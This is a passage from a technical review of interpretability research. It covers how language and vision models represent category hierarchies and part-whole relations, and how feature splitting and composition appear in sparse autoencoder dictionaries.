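They then ran Park and colleagues' orthogonality test on artificial vectors built only from the fitted curve, again drawing 70% of the words separately for each category. The steps from parent to child were close to orthogonal to the parent, but this did not hold for randomly chosen parents. So the test can give a positive result from just a table of distances between words, without a language model.

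The two accounts still differ in what they predict:

- **Exactness.** An ideal category vector, in Park and colleagues' theory, is exactly orthogonal to its refinements. Co-occurrence gives only approximate right angles, even with no noise in the counts.
- **Order.** Co-occurrence predicts that broad splits account for more of the variation than narrow ones. The orthogonality theorem doesn't rank them.
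- **Control.** Park and colleagues define a category vector by its effect on the output, so a true one must change the target category without side effects. Co-occurrence makes no such promise.

On the first two points, the evidence favours the co-occurrence explanation. This explanation predicts the order that Nava and Wyart found. Measured cosines are also only close to 0, though Park and colleagues never expected training to produce exact representations. Word counts are sufficient to produce the geometry, but this doesn't show that they are its only cause in Gemma or that the model doesn't use the geometry.

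The co-occurrence account also weakens the link between this geometry and is-a relations, because the theorem uses only the number of steps between words. If co-occurrence fell with distance in the same way along a tree of parts, that tree would produce the same pattern of splits.

### Inside the model

Whitening the unembeddings only gives information about the final layer, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, but researchers often train SAEs on earlier layers. Token vectors also can't represent a concept that takes several tokens to write, such as "Babe Ruth". Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, where they study four Llama and Qwen models on hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

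Their method fits a linear map from the model's representation of a child at one layer to its representation of the parent at a later layer. Inverting the map gives a direction for each parent in the space of the children's activations. The researchers fitted the maps on some branches, such as Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on others, such as Asia and Africa. They used only facts the model already answered correctly.

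On Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the correct parent 75% of the time, compared with 55% for a standard linear classifier. Across the four models, accuracy was between 74% and 84%, and it fell below 2% when the researchers shuffled the parent labels within each level. Subtracting the old parent's direction and adding a new one also changed behaviour, making the model favour the new parent in 56% of cases, while random changes of the same size did so in about 0.1%.

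These controls are stronger than those for the final layer because success requires matching particular children to particular parents. But they support a weaker conclusion, since Sakata and colleagues show that parents are linearly readable, not that refinements are orthogonal to them. Some of the relations are also part-whole rather than is-a, because the prompts for places have the form "Tokyo is part of".

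Being able to read a category's parent from a model's representations doesn't guarantee a consistent hierarchy. For "dolphin", the method correctly identified the parent as "Cetacea", the group that includes whales and dolphins, but one level up it gave "fish" rather than "mammal". Identifying a parent also didn't guarantee control over the model's answer. In the larger Qwen model, the directions identified an organism's parent 80% of the time but could change the answer in only 12% of cases.

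### What this allows a flat dictionary to do

If a child really is its parent's vector plus an orthogonal refinement, a flat dictionary can express the taxonomy exactly. For the four-word example, let one latent have the direction (1, 1, 1, 0) for "animal", and let three others have the refinements for "mammal", "bird" and "fish". A fifth has the vector for "oak". The encoder takes the dot product of the input with each direction, divides by the direction's squared length and applies the ReLU:

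| Input | "animal" | "mammal" refinement | "bird" refinement | "fish" refinement | "oak" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| owl | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| trout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| an unspecified animal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| oak | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every reconstruction is perfect, and the parent latent fires on all its cases. For the dog, the sum is (1, 1, 1, 0) + (2, −1, −1, 0) = (3, 0, 0, 0).

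A child's vector always equals its parent's plus the difference between them, whether or not that difference is orthogonal to the parent's vector. Orthogonality makes the latents easy to read, because the "animal" latent then has the same strength on a dog as on an owl, and an unspecified animal doesn't activate any refinement. Park and colleagues recommend refinements because the full vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" point in similar directions and may be hard for an SAE to separate. A result from Garg and colleagues also favours refinements. If the vectors that represent and read features all have lengths near 1, different features must have nearly orthogonal directions. "Animal" and the mammal refinement can satisfy that condition, but "animal" and the full "mammal" vector generally can't.

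Researchers have since designed SAEs around this geometry, because the sparsity penalty in an ordinary SAE discourages it. A single latent with the full "mammal" direction reconstructs the dog perfectly, as do separate latents for "animal" and the refinement. With all directions scaled to length 1, the single latent needs an activation of 3, while the two separate latents need a total of $\sqrt{3} + \sqrt{6} \approx 4.2$. The penalty is therefore lower when "animal" doesn't fire on dogs.

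## How parts and wholes appear in model representations

A dog's vector can be the vector for "mammal" plus a refinement, because a dog has all the properties of a mammal. But if you add up the vectors for the parts of several objects, the sum doesn't record which part belongs to which object. There is much less evidence on how models handle this than on how they represent categories. Most of the findings come from one or two studies of a few models, and part-of relations have no theory comparable to the one for is-a relations.

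### The binding problem

Imagine a red cup with a blue handle beside a blue cup with a red handle. If we swap the handles, each cup has a handle of its own colour. Suppose a model represents each scene as a sum of features, with vectors $r$, $b$, $c$ and $h$ for red, blue, cup and handle. The original scene gives

$$(r + c) + (b + h) + (b + c) + (r + h) = 2r + 2b + 2c + 2h$$

and the scene with swapped handles gives

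$$(r + c) + (r + h) + (b + c) + (b + h) = 2r + 2b + 2c + 2h$$

The two sums are identical, so no method of reading them could tell the scenes apart. This is the binding problem, which also occurs in people. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* that people with Balint's syndrome, a neurological disorder, still perceive features but have trouble combining them into objects.

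A model could avoid the problem by giving each combination its own direction, called a conjunctive feature. The feature has to include the whole as well as the part and its colour, as in "blue handle on a red cup", because both scenes contain a red cup, a blue cup, a red handle and a blue handle. The number of features grows quickly. Twenty kinds of whole and 30 kinds of part need only 50 separate features, but 20 × 30 = 600 conjunctive ones if every part can occur in every whole. Allowing ten colours for the part and ten for the whole raises the number to 60,000.

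Tagging each item with its role is more systematic. In the tensor products that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, the model multiplies a vector for the item (the filler) by a vector for its role, which gives a table of numbers, and then adds up the tables. For the cups, let the filler be the handle's colour and the role be the colour of the cup it belongs to, with red as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 1). The two scenes are now different:

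$$b\,r^\top + r\,b^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad r\,r^\top + b\,b^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying a table by a role vector recovers the filler. The first table times red gives (0, 1), so the red cup has a blue handle. If the part vectors are all at right angles to one another, and so are the whole vectors, 30 parts and 20 wholes still need a table of 600 numbers. Vectors with fewer entries would make the table smaller, but they would overlap and cause some interference.

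The model could also keep objects apart by representing them at different positions (tokens of a text or patches of an image). Each cup then has its own vector. But we still can't tell from $r + c + b + h$ whether the cup or its handle is red. If the handle has its own patch, the model needs to record which cup the handle belongs to.

### What an SAE can see

A standard SAE reads the activation of one token or patch at a time. It can learn conjunctive features, because each is an ordinary direction. It can also learn the pairs in a tensor product, since each pair is a single direction once we write the table out as one long vector. But the resulting list would not record what the pairs share. The directions for "car wheel" and "bicycle wheel" both contain the wheel vector, yet their dot product is

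$$(\mathrm{wheel} \cdot \mathrm{wheel}) \times (\mathrm{car} \cdot \mathrm{bicycle})$$

This is zero if the vectors for "car" and "bicycle" are at right angles, so comparing the latents' directions wouldn't reveal the common part.

An SAE can detect a relation between positions only if the model has copied information about the whole into the part's activation. For example, the model might add "on a car" to the activation of a patch that shows a wheel.

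Mencattini and colleagues propose a partial remedy, Spatial-SAE, whose training loss encourages neighbouring patches to share latents while still allowing local detail. On synthetic data, it recovered the true concepts better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 settings. However, a fixed grid determines which patches count as neighbours, so a patch showing a cup's handle has the same neighbours whether they show that cup or another cup behind it.

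### Hinton's proposals

Hinton (1988), in *Representing part-whole hierarchies in connectionist networks*, used a network that recognises four-letter words to explain the drawback of representing conjunctions of letter and position. The network has one unit for H as the first letter, another for H as the second letter, and so on, and each unit needs its own knowledge of what an H looks like. Hinton argued that a part-whole relationship involves three things: the part, the whole and the role that the part plays in the whole. A computer program can store the role by putting a pointer in a particular field of a record. A connection between two units has no such field, so the units themselves have to combine an identity with a role. This scheme doesn't specify how the four H units are related, and neither would a flat dictionary with four "H" latents.

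One alternative was to recognise the letters one at a time with a shared module, which is slower. Hinton's more radical suggestion was to let the same units represent different levels of the hierarchy at different times, since a picture on the wall of a room may itself show a room. He returned to the problem in a 1990 journal article, *Mapping part-whole hierarchies into connectionist networks*.

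Three decades later, Hinton (2021), in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, described the difficulty as how to allocate neurons. Every image has a different tree of parts, but a network can't assign new neurons to each node for each image. Earlier "capsule" networks reserved a group of neurons for each type of part in each region of the image. This forces a choice about whether a car headlight and an eye are the same type of part. If they share a capsule, it can't predict whether the whole is a car or a face. If they have separate capsules, the network can't use the similarity between how a headlight relates to a car and how an eye relates to a face.

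Hinton's proposed system, GLOM, would give each location in an image several vectors, one per level. A spot on a face might have vectors for a nostril, a nose, a face and a person. All locations on the same nose would converge to the same nose vector, forming an "island" inside a larger island for the face. These nested islands would represent the part-whole tree. An SAE applied to one location could find latents for noses and faces, but we would have to compare locations to learn which nose belonged to which face. Hinton stated that GLOM was an idea and not a working system.

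### Part-of in language models

Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, tested Llama-2-7b, its chat version and GPT-4 on part-whole relations in three ways. They took pairs such as wheel and car from ConceptNet, a database of commonsense facts, and from lists of properties that people had given for everyday objects.

Each model first answered questions such as "Is the wheel a part of the car?" If it answered correctly, it was asked the reverse, "Is the car a part of the wheel?" A model passed only if it got both right, because two different things can't be parts of each other. On the ConceptNet pairs, GPT-4 passed 69% of the time with questions and 66% with true-or-false statements. The Llama models scored around chance or lower.

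The models were much better at listing parts. The chat version of Llama listed 4,242 correct parts for 761 objects, at 92.9% accuracy. GPT-4 listed 11,627 parts for 847 objects, and 97.5% of those in a checked sample were correct. But when the researchers turned these lists back into questions, GPT-4 answered correctly for only 81% of the parts it had listed, and Llama for fewer than half.

Prompting can understate what a model has learned, so Proietti and Lenci also compared the probabilities of sentences. For about 75% of part-whole pairs, the Llama models gave the correct sentence, such as "The wheel is a part of the car", a higher probability than the reversed one. For unrelated objects, such as a zebra and a table, each order had the higher probability about half the time.

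The third test concerned the vectors for words at the models' input and output. If part-of has a direction of its own, the step from "car" to "wheel" should resemble the step from "bird" to "wing". An earlier study by Park, Choe and Veitch had tested 27 concepts for such directions, and part-whole was the only one it judged non-linear. That verdict rested on just 13 pairs of very different types. Proietti and Lenci used 1,742 pairs and averaged the differences:

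$$v_{\text{part-of}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\mathrm{part}_i - \mathrm{whole}_i)$$

Each pair was tested against the average direction of the other pairs. Between 69% and 73% of the pairs pointed at least slightly along that direction, compared with an expected 50% for random pairs. But only 10% to 14% aligned with it more strongly than the best random pair.

Separate directions for four object classes worked much better within each class. The table gives the average dot product of each group of pairs with each direction. Random pairs average about 0.

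| Pairs | Vehicle direction | Mammal direction | Building direction | Bird direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 33 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Mammals | −2 | 34 | 4 | 9 |
| Buildings | −1 | 4 | 32 | −2 |
| Birds | −2 | 8 | 3 | 44 |

Proietti and Lenci conclude that the models encode "parts of vehicles" and "parts of birds" but no general part-of relation. The absence of a general relation is better supported, since such a relation should have made the four directions similar. The evidence for category-specific relations is confounded because the 51 vehicle pairs use only seven vehicles, so many of the pairs subtract the same vector. Even if all word vectors were unrelated and equally long, "wheel − car" and "door − car" would have a cosine of 0.5 just because both subtract "car". Comparing the vehicle pairs with random pairs doesn't control for this.

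Proietti and Lenci call the models' competence "quasi-semantic" because the models name parts fluently but don't reliably draw the simplest inference about them. Llama-2 and GPT-4 date from 2023, so the prompting scores are a poor guide to current models. The geometric result may hold for longer, but it covers only the vectors for isolated words. The closest positive result from within the models' layers is Sakata and colleagues' finding on places. Places nest as categories do, so this finding may not generalize well to parts of objects, such as the wheels of a car.

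### Binding in vision models

A vision transformer divides an image into small patches and treats each one as a token. Li and colleagues trained probes to decide from the activations $x$ and $y$ of two patches whether both belong to the same object. Their best probe multiplies the two activations together:

$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, and $W_1$, $W_2$ and $b$ are learned parameters. On DINOv2-Large, a model trained on images without labels, the probe was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". Accuracy was 82.9% for CLIP, which learns from captioned images, but only 76.3% for MAE, which learns to fill in missing patches. Binding therefore depends on how a model is trained, and the architecture alone doesn't guarantee it.

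A linear probe, which scores each patch in a pair and adds the two scores, did significantly worse. If the model marks patches of one cup with +1 and patches of another with −1, the product of two marks is 1 for the same cup and −1 for different cups. Their sum is 2 or −2 for the same cup and 0 for different cups, so no single threshold on the sum separates the cases. Whether two patches belong to the same object depends on whether their activations match, so a latent computed from a single activation cannot represent it.

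An SAE might still learn the marks themselves. Li and colleagues placed four identical red cars in an image and computed the differences in activations between corresponding patches of the first car and each of the others. These differences formed a separate cluster for each of the other cars, so something in the activations distinguished the copies. Shuffling the binding component among patches also lowered the score for outlining individual objects from 35.1% to 28.2%. In another test image, the middle layers separated one red car from another, while later layers increasingly grouped them together.

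The headline accuracy overstates how complete binding is, because two random patches of an object are usually close together. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) measured how the signal changes with distance in DINOv3, a newer version of the model. For the largest objects, the probe's average probability that two patches belonged to the same object fell from 0.74 for near neighbours to 0.50 for the most distant pairs. The probes were also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes.

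Singal also tested parts, using images in which annotators had marked both objects and their parts. The probe grouped a patch of a mug's handle with the rest of the mug as often as it grouped two patches of the mug. The model thus binds parts to their wholes, but this signal doesn't show which patch is on the part. Neither study could have detected that, because all of the pairwise probes were symmetric. Their output is the same for "handle, mug" as for "mug, handle", whereas the part-of relation holds in only one direction.

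### Adding a second level of slots

Some researchers build the grouping into the model. In Slot Attention, a small set of vectors called slots compete for the patches of an image, so that ideally each slot represents one object. The slots usually form a flat list. In *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) added a second level in two ways. Their top-down model finds seven objects and then divides each into four parts. Their bottom-up model finds 32 parts and then groups them into seven objects.

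Both models were trained to reconstruct DINOv2's activations. A language model then used the slots to write captions and answer questions about images. The caption score measures agreement with human-written captions.

| Input to the language model | Caption score | Questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| 7 flat slots | 99.34 | 47.45% |
| 35 flat slots | 99.21 | 48.09% |
| Top-down, objects and parts (35 slots) | 99.85 | 48.41% |
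| Top-down, parts only (28 slots) | 100.16 | 48.63% |
| Bottom-up, objects and parts (39 slots) | 97.19 | 47.46% |
| All patches, ungrouped | 104.06 | 49.28% |

Adding the second level improved question-answering performance by about one percentage point over seven flat slots. Using more flat slots produced two-thirds of that gain, and the remaining 0.3 points are within the variation between training runs. Part slots alone did slightly better than both levels together, and the original patches did best.

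The learned parts also seldom matched the parts people recognise. On PACO, a dataset with annotated object parts, the top-down model located 2.2% of the parts and the bottom-up model 1.7%. When a model located both a part and its object, it assigned the part to the right object at least 96% of the time, but it located both for fewer than 1% of the annotated parts. The top-down model's high accuracy is also partly built in, because the model searches for parts only inside objects it has already found. *SynDaCaTE* (2025), a synthetic test set, separates finding the parts in an image from assembling them into wholes. The two slot models above mostly fail at the first task, so their results are weak evidence about the second.

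### Latents for object parts

Flat dictionaries contain latents for parts. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) notes that latents in vision models often correspond to an object part, a texture or an element of the scene. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) examines a network trained to distinguish 70 families of aircraft. An SAE trained on the network's final feature stage had 8,192 latents, including ones for landing gear, cockpits, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings.

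Several of these latents were specific to one kind of aircraft. The 50 patches that most strongly activated one landing-gear latent all showed Boeing 737s, and the top 50 for another all showed Dash 8s. One window latent responded mainly to business jets and another to airliners. These look like the conjunctive features needed to address the binding problem, with a single feature for "737 landing gear" instead of separate features for "landing gear" and "737". But the network's task was to tell aircraft apart, and such combinations help with that even if the network never binds parts to wholes. SAEs also tend to merge concepts that occur together, such as "red" and "triangle", so the combinations may come from the SAE's dictionary rather than the network.

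The latents were also imprecise. The one for 737 landing gear sometimes fired on engines, and none of the eight that Sharma selected for closer study responded to just one well-defined part. Blurring the area around a latent's strongest patch changed the network's prediction in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random area. Switching off the latent everywhere in the image never changed the prediction. The latents therefore mark regions that influence the network's prediction, but no single latent was essential to recognising the aircraft.

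### The car circuit

None of these latents has a recorded link to a latent for the whole aircraft. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) found a part-whole link between individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, by examining the weights between layers. One neuron detects cars, and neurons in the preceding layers detect wheels and windows. The car neuron responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

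In a simplified version, the car neuron gives weights of +1 each to a window at the top and a wheel at the bottom, and −1 each to a wheel at the top and a window at the bottom. An upright car scores 1 + 1 = 2. An upside-down car scores −2, which the ReLU sets to 0. The two images contain the same parts, so a plain sum of "wheel" and "window" would not distinguish them. The weights contain all three things Hinton listed: the part is the wheel neuron, the whole is the car neuron, and the role is the position at which the weight applies. A flat dictionary trained on one layer could include latents for wheels, windows and cars, but it would omit these weights.

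The same network detects dog heads from eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. It uses separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, then combines the two. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have responded to the right parts in any arrangement.

The car neuron's part-whole structure is harder to see in the next layer, where the network spreads its representation of cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, an early example of superposition. SAEs are meant to undo this mixing, so an SAE might recover a "car" latent there, but a researcher would still have to trace the weights back to earlier layers to find the car's parts.

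A strong weight between two features shows only that one is evidence for the other, so weights alone are no better than co-occurrence for determining that a snout is part of a dog but a leash is not.

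## Feature splitting: one general feature becomes several narrow ones

Flat dictionaries of different sizes can describe the same inputs at different levels of generality. Bricken and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on their one-layer language model. The smallest had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and symbols. The middle one had three: one fired mainly on letters in base64, another on digits, and another on strings that encode ordinary text. The largest had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

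*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats each latent as the set of inputs that activate it. If $\theta$ is a latent in the smaller dictionary and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$ are latents in the larger one, a split means that

$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \varnothing \ \text{ for } j \neq l$$

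In an ideal split, the narrow latents together cover what the broad one covered and barely overlap. Real splits are messier. Bricken and colleagues found that latents merged as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, so the links between latents in different dictionaries didn't form a tree.

### Why narrow latents win

Peng and colleagues explain splitting with a family of three features: pet, dog and cat. Suppose their directions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so every dog has the activation (1, 1, 0) and every cat (1, 0, 1). The best dictionary then depends on how many latents the family gets:

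| Latents for the family | Directions | Active on a dog | Squared error on a dog | Does one latent fire on all pets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, ½, ½) | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | no |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | yes |

Going from one latent to two removes the reconstruction error but loses the general latent. Adding a third latent restores "pet" but doubles the number of active latents without improving the reconstruction. As with "animal" and "mammal", the sparsity penalty is lower without the general latent, so training favours the two narrow latents and can use the third for something else.

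That result depends on "pet" and "dog" always being equally strong. A text about pet care that mentions a dog once might have the activation (2, 1, 0). The combined dog latent can at best return (1.5, 1.5, 0), an error of 0.5, while separate latents for "pet" and "dog" reconstruct the activation exactly. Varying strengths are therefore a reason to keep the general latent.

### Counting splits

Chanin and colleagues measure splitting with k-sparse probes, which are linear probes that may use only the $k$ most useful latents. For each letter of the alphabet, they trained probes to detect tokens that start with it, increasing $k$ from 1 to 15. They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of its detections that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of the letter's tokens that it detects):

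$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

They count a split when giving the probe one more latent raises its F1 score by more than 0.03. They applied this test to Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 7112 fired on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and latent 7657 on those starting with a capital "L". Adding a second latent raised the probe's score for "L" sharply but hardly changed its score for "N". Splits were more common in SAEs with a lower L0, as we would expect from the pet example.

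The measure works best when a concept splits into a few large pieces. Suppose each latent fires only on tokens that start with its letter. A latent that covers 90% of a letter's tokens has an F1 of 0.95, so a second one that covers the rest adds 0.05, which counts as a split. But if the letter splits into 100 equal pieces, a second latent adds only 0.02, which is too little to count. *Tree SAE* (2026) reuses the method and requires an F1 above 0.4 before it counts a latent as representing a first letter. In an even five-way split, each latent would score only 0.33, so none would count.

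### Red triangles and circles

Splitting is easy to confuse with composition, in which an SAE merges independent features into one latent. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, with two active on every input. A larger SAE could have nine, one for each combination, such as "red triangle" or "blue square", with only one active on every input. The sparsity penalty is lower with the nine latents, although they add no information.

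Latents for red, green and blue triangles replace a general "triangle" latent, so "triangle" has split. The same nine latents also split "red", "green" and "blue" by shape. A red triangle belongs equally under "red" and "triangle", so no single tree can capture all of these relationships.

Comparing decoder directions doesn't distinguish splitting from composition. *Tree SAE* measures composition by taking each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent and averaging the results. If the underlying features are at right angles, "red triangle" and "red square" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and so do the split latents for dogs and cats, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1).

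There is less direct evidence of composition than its intuitive appeal suggests. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reported composition in a model with two hidden dimensions. After a reader worked through the mathematics, one of the researchers conceded that the true features of the first dataset weren't the intended ones, so the SAE wasn't really composing anything.

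Narrow latents can also come from a continuous feature, such as hue. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs on points around a circle. The loss kept falling as dozens of latents covered ever smaller arcs. The boundaries between arcs are arbitrary, so the latents don't represent subcategories. An SAE might even keep dividing a circular feature that occurs often instead of using those latents to find rarer features.

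An SAE could also represent a continuous feature with a small group of latents whose directions span the whole shape and whose strengths record the position on it. Bhalla, Fel and Rager (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that trained SAEs mix this solution with tiling, which makes the shape hard to see in any individual latent.

### Taking Einstein apart

If an SAE's latents are compositions, their decoder directions should be sums of simpler directions. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* tested this by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The original SAE had 49,152 latents and read activations from GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four to describe each direction.

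A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science (0.31), prominent figures (0.30), astronomy (0.25), German names and words (0.21), electricity and energy (0.20) and words starting with a capital E (0.19), with activations in parentheses. The list doesn't show how each item relates to Einstein. He was an instance of a scientist, being German was one of his attributes, and the capital E is part of his name.

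Leask and colleagues checked such decompositions by giving a language model descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking it to pick that latent from five candidates. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so its decompositions leave out much of what distinguishes each latent.

The method also shows how some latents split. In an SAE with 24,576 latents, a latent for the word "talk" had a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the SAE twice as large, it had split into several latents, including one for "talk" as a noun and one for "talk" at the start of a sentence. These kept the parent's meta-latent and added others that refined it, such as one for verbs used as nouns. Bart and colleagues suspect that this pattern arose partly because they trained this meta-SAE on dictionaries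 of eight sizes together, where the broad direction occurred often.

Editing the meta-latents changed some of GPT-2's predictions about a city without changing others. By removing three meta-latents from the latent for Tokyo and adding one from the latent for Paris, the researchers made French and the euro the most likely of the tested answers about Tokyo, while Japan remained the most likely country. They found no combination that changed the language without the currency. One edit that made GPT-2 place Tokyo in France involved adding a meta-latent for words containing "-us", and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

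A reader objected that one could probably train a lossy meta-SAE even on an ideal dictionary. Someone replied that an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating its latents, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find. The geometry of Park and colleagues partly supports the reply. If the dictionary stored "animal" and an orthogonal refinement for "mammal", the two directions would share no component. Finding shared components therefore suggests that the SAE has learned whole concepts instead of refinements. It doesn't establish that the meta-latents are more basic than the SAE's latents, and Bart and colleagues don't claim this.

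### Swapping latents between dictionaries

Some latents in a larger SAE have no counterpart in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to separate these from refinements. The method moves latents from the larger SAE into the smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. The error should fall if a latent carries new information and rise if it overlaps with existing latents, because the combined SAE then adds the same information twice.

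Testing every combination of latents would take too long, but comparing decoder directions is a shortcut. For GPT-2, a latent in the larger SAE counted as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with that of every latent in the smaller SAE. Otherwise, it counted as a reconstruction latent, which can replace similar latents in the smaller SAE. In one SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents were novel compared with an SAE half its size. One of these fired on "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

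Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggests they are compositions of those latents. The cut-off may miss other compositions. A latent that combines two orthogonal features equally has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, just enough to count as a reconstruction. One that combines three equally has a similarity of 0.58 with each and would count as novel. But novel latents tended to reduce the error when added, so they can't all be combinations of features the smaller SAE already had.

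Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be divided further). They conclude that no SAE width is likely to provide such a set, because small SAEs miss features and large ones combine them. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. Their evidence comes from two small language models and doesn't include the largest SAEs.

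### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that a canonical set could exist and that large SAEs approach it. Their theory assumes that the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly, with at most $K$ features active on any input. It also assumes that the features' directions are distinct enough that no two different combinations of at most $K$ features produce the same activation. They call such features atomic features, or atoms.

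They prove that if the atoms occur in every combination of $K$ and their strengths vary freely, the dictionary of atoms is the only efficient one. Under these conditions, no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer active latents, and any exact dictionary with fewer latents in total must sometimes use at least $2K$ at once.

The nine colour–shape latents, which seem to be a counterexample to the theorem, can use one active latent where the atoms need two only because "red" and "triangle" have fixed strengths. If the two strengths vary separately, a single "red triangle" latent can't reproduce both. Whether combined latents reduce the number of active latents therefore depends on how freely strengths vary in real activations. The theorem assumes that they vary freely but doesn't show it.

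Real SAEs have fewer latents than there are atoms and reconstruct activations imperfectly. For this case, the researchers prove that, with the right sparsity, larger SAEs recover a growing set of the most common atoms (the "recovery principle"). Many latents should therefore persist as SAEs grow. On the two embedding models, 73% and 69% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text also shared 26% to 59% of their directions, whereas principal components mostly shared none.

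The theory also predicts that a parent latent lost to splitting should return in a larger SAE. The table shows how much of each group the most general latent for texts starting with "a" detected in the Gemini embedding model:

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

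In the middle SAE, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each contained part of the "a" direction. The general latent reappeared in the largest SAE, alongside the narrow ones.

Width may not be the cause of splitting. The smallest SAEs could use 32 latents per input, while the two largest could use 128. When Peng and colleagues let the small SAEs use 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They infer that splitting may come mainly from a sparsity limit that is too tight.

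This is a possible reply to Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 dictionaries grew 128-fold while their average L0 stayed between 35 and 44. Peng and colleagues would expect such dictionaries to merge atoms. They would also expect small dictionaries to be incomplete, so they would dispute only the claim that large dictionaries can't be atomic. But nobody knows the right $K$ for a language model, and the recovery theorem's guarantee covers only a small fraction of a dictionary's latents. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* had already found splitting in embedding models too.

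### Latents that fire together

If general latents remain alongside narrow ones, the two should fire together. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for groups of latents that fire together in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They scored each pair by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens that activate both latents divided by the number that activate at least one, and kept the strongest links.

Some of the resulting clusters had a hub with spokes. In Gemma, a hub fired on the word "of" in phrases about quantity, while its spokes distinguished cases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". The "some of" and "all of" spokes fired together on intermediate phrases, with "some of" stronger for "many of" and "all of" stronger for "almost all of". That hub behaves like a parent. But in a GPT-2 cluster with a spoke for each day of the week, the hub marked day names without a space before them. It would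 have looked like another "Tuesday" latent if examined alone.

The clusters became smaller and rarer as the SAEs grew. We'd expect this if general latents disappear, and it is evidence against parent latents returning in large SAEs. But the number of active latents levelled off at about 30 per token in GPT-2, so a tight sparsity limit could again be the cause.

Jaccard similarity is also a poor way to find a feature's parent. In the invented photographs used earlier to compare is-a and part-of relations, it is 0.52 for leashes and dogs but 0.20 for dogs and mammals, because most of the mammals aren't dogs.

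### Defect or evidence?

Some researchers treat splitting as a defect because it can remove a general concept from the dictionary. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, instead call it "direct evidence of the underlying hierarchy represented in the model". Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. As a dictionary grows, narrow latents replace general ones.
2. The narrow latents match distinctions that the model makes.
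3. Those distinctions are nested inside the general concept in the model itself.
4. Linking general latents to the narrow ones that replace them therefore recovers the model's hierarchy.

Both sides accept the first step, and Luo and colleagues agree that the sparsity objective can explain it. Some good evidence supports the second. Bricken and colleagues found that two latents for "the" affected the model's predictions differently. The one for mathematical text made words such as "denominator" more likely, while a narrower one for machine-learning text made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely.

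The third step is the weak one, because an SAE can also produce narrow latents from independent colours and shapes, or from a circle, where there is no hierarchy to find. At best, then, splitting suggests candidate hierarchies. Luo and colleagues' method gives each latent at most one parent, so it would have to place "red triangle" under either "red" or "triangle".

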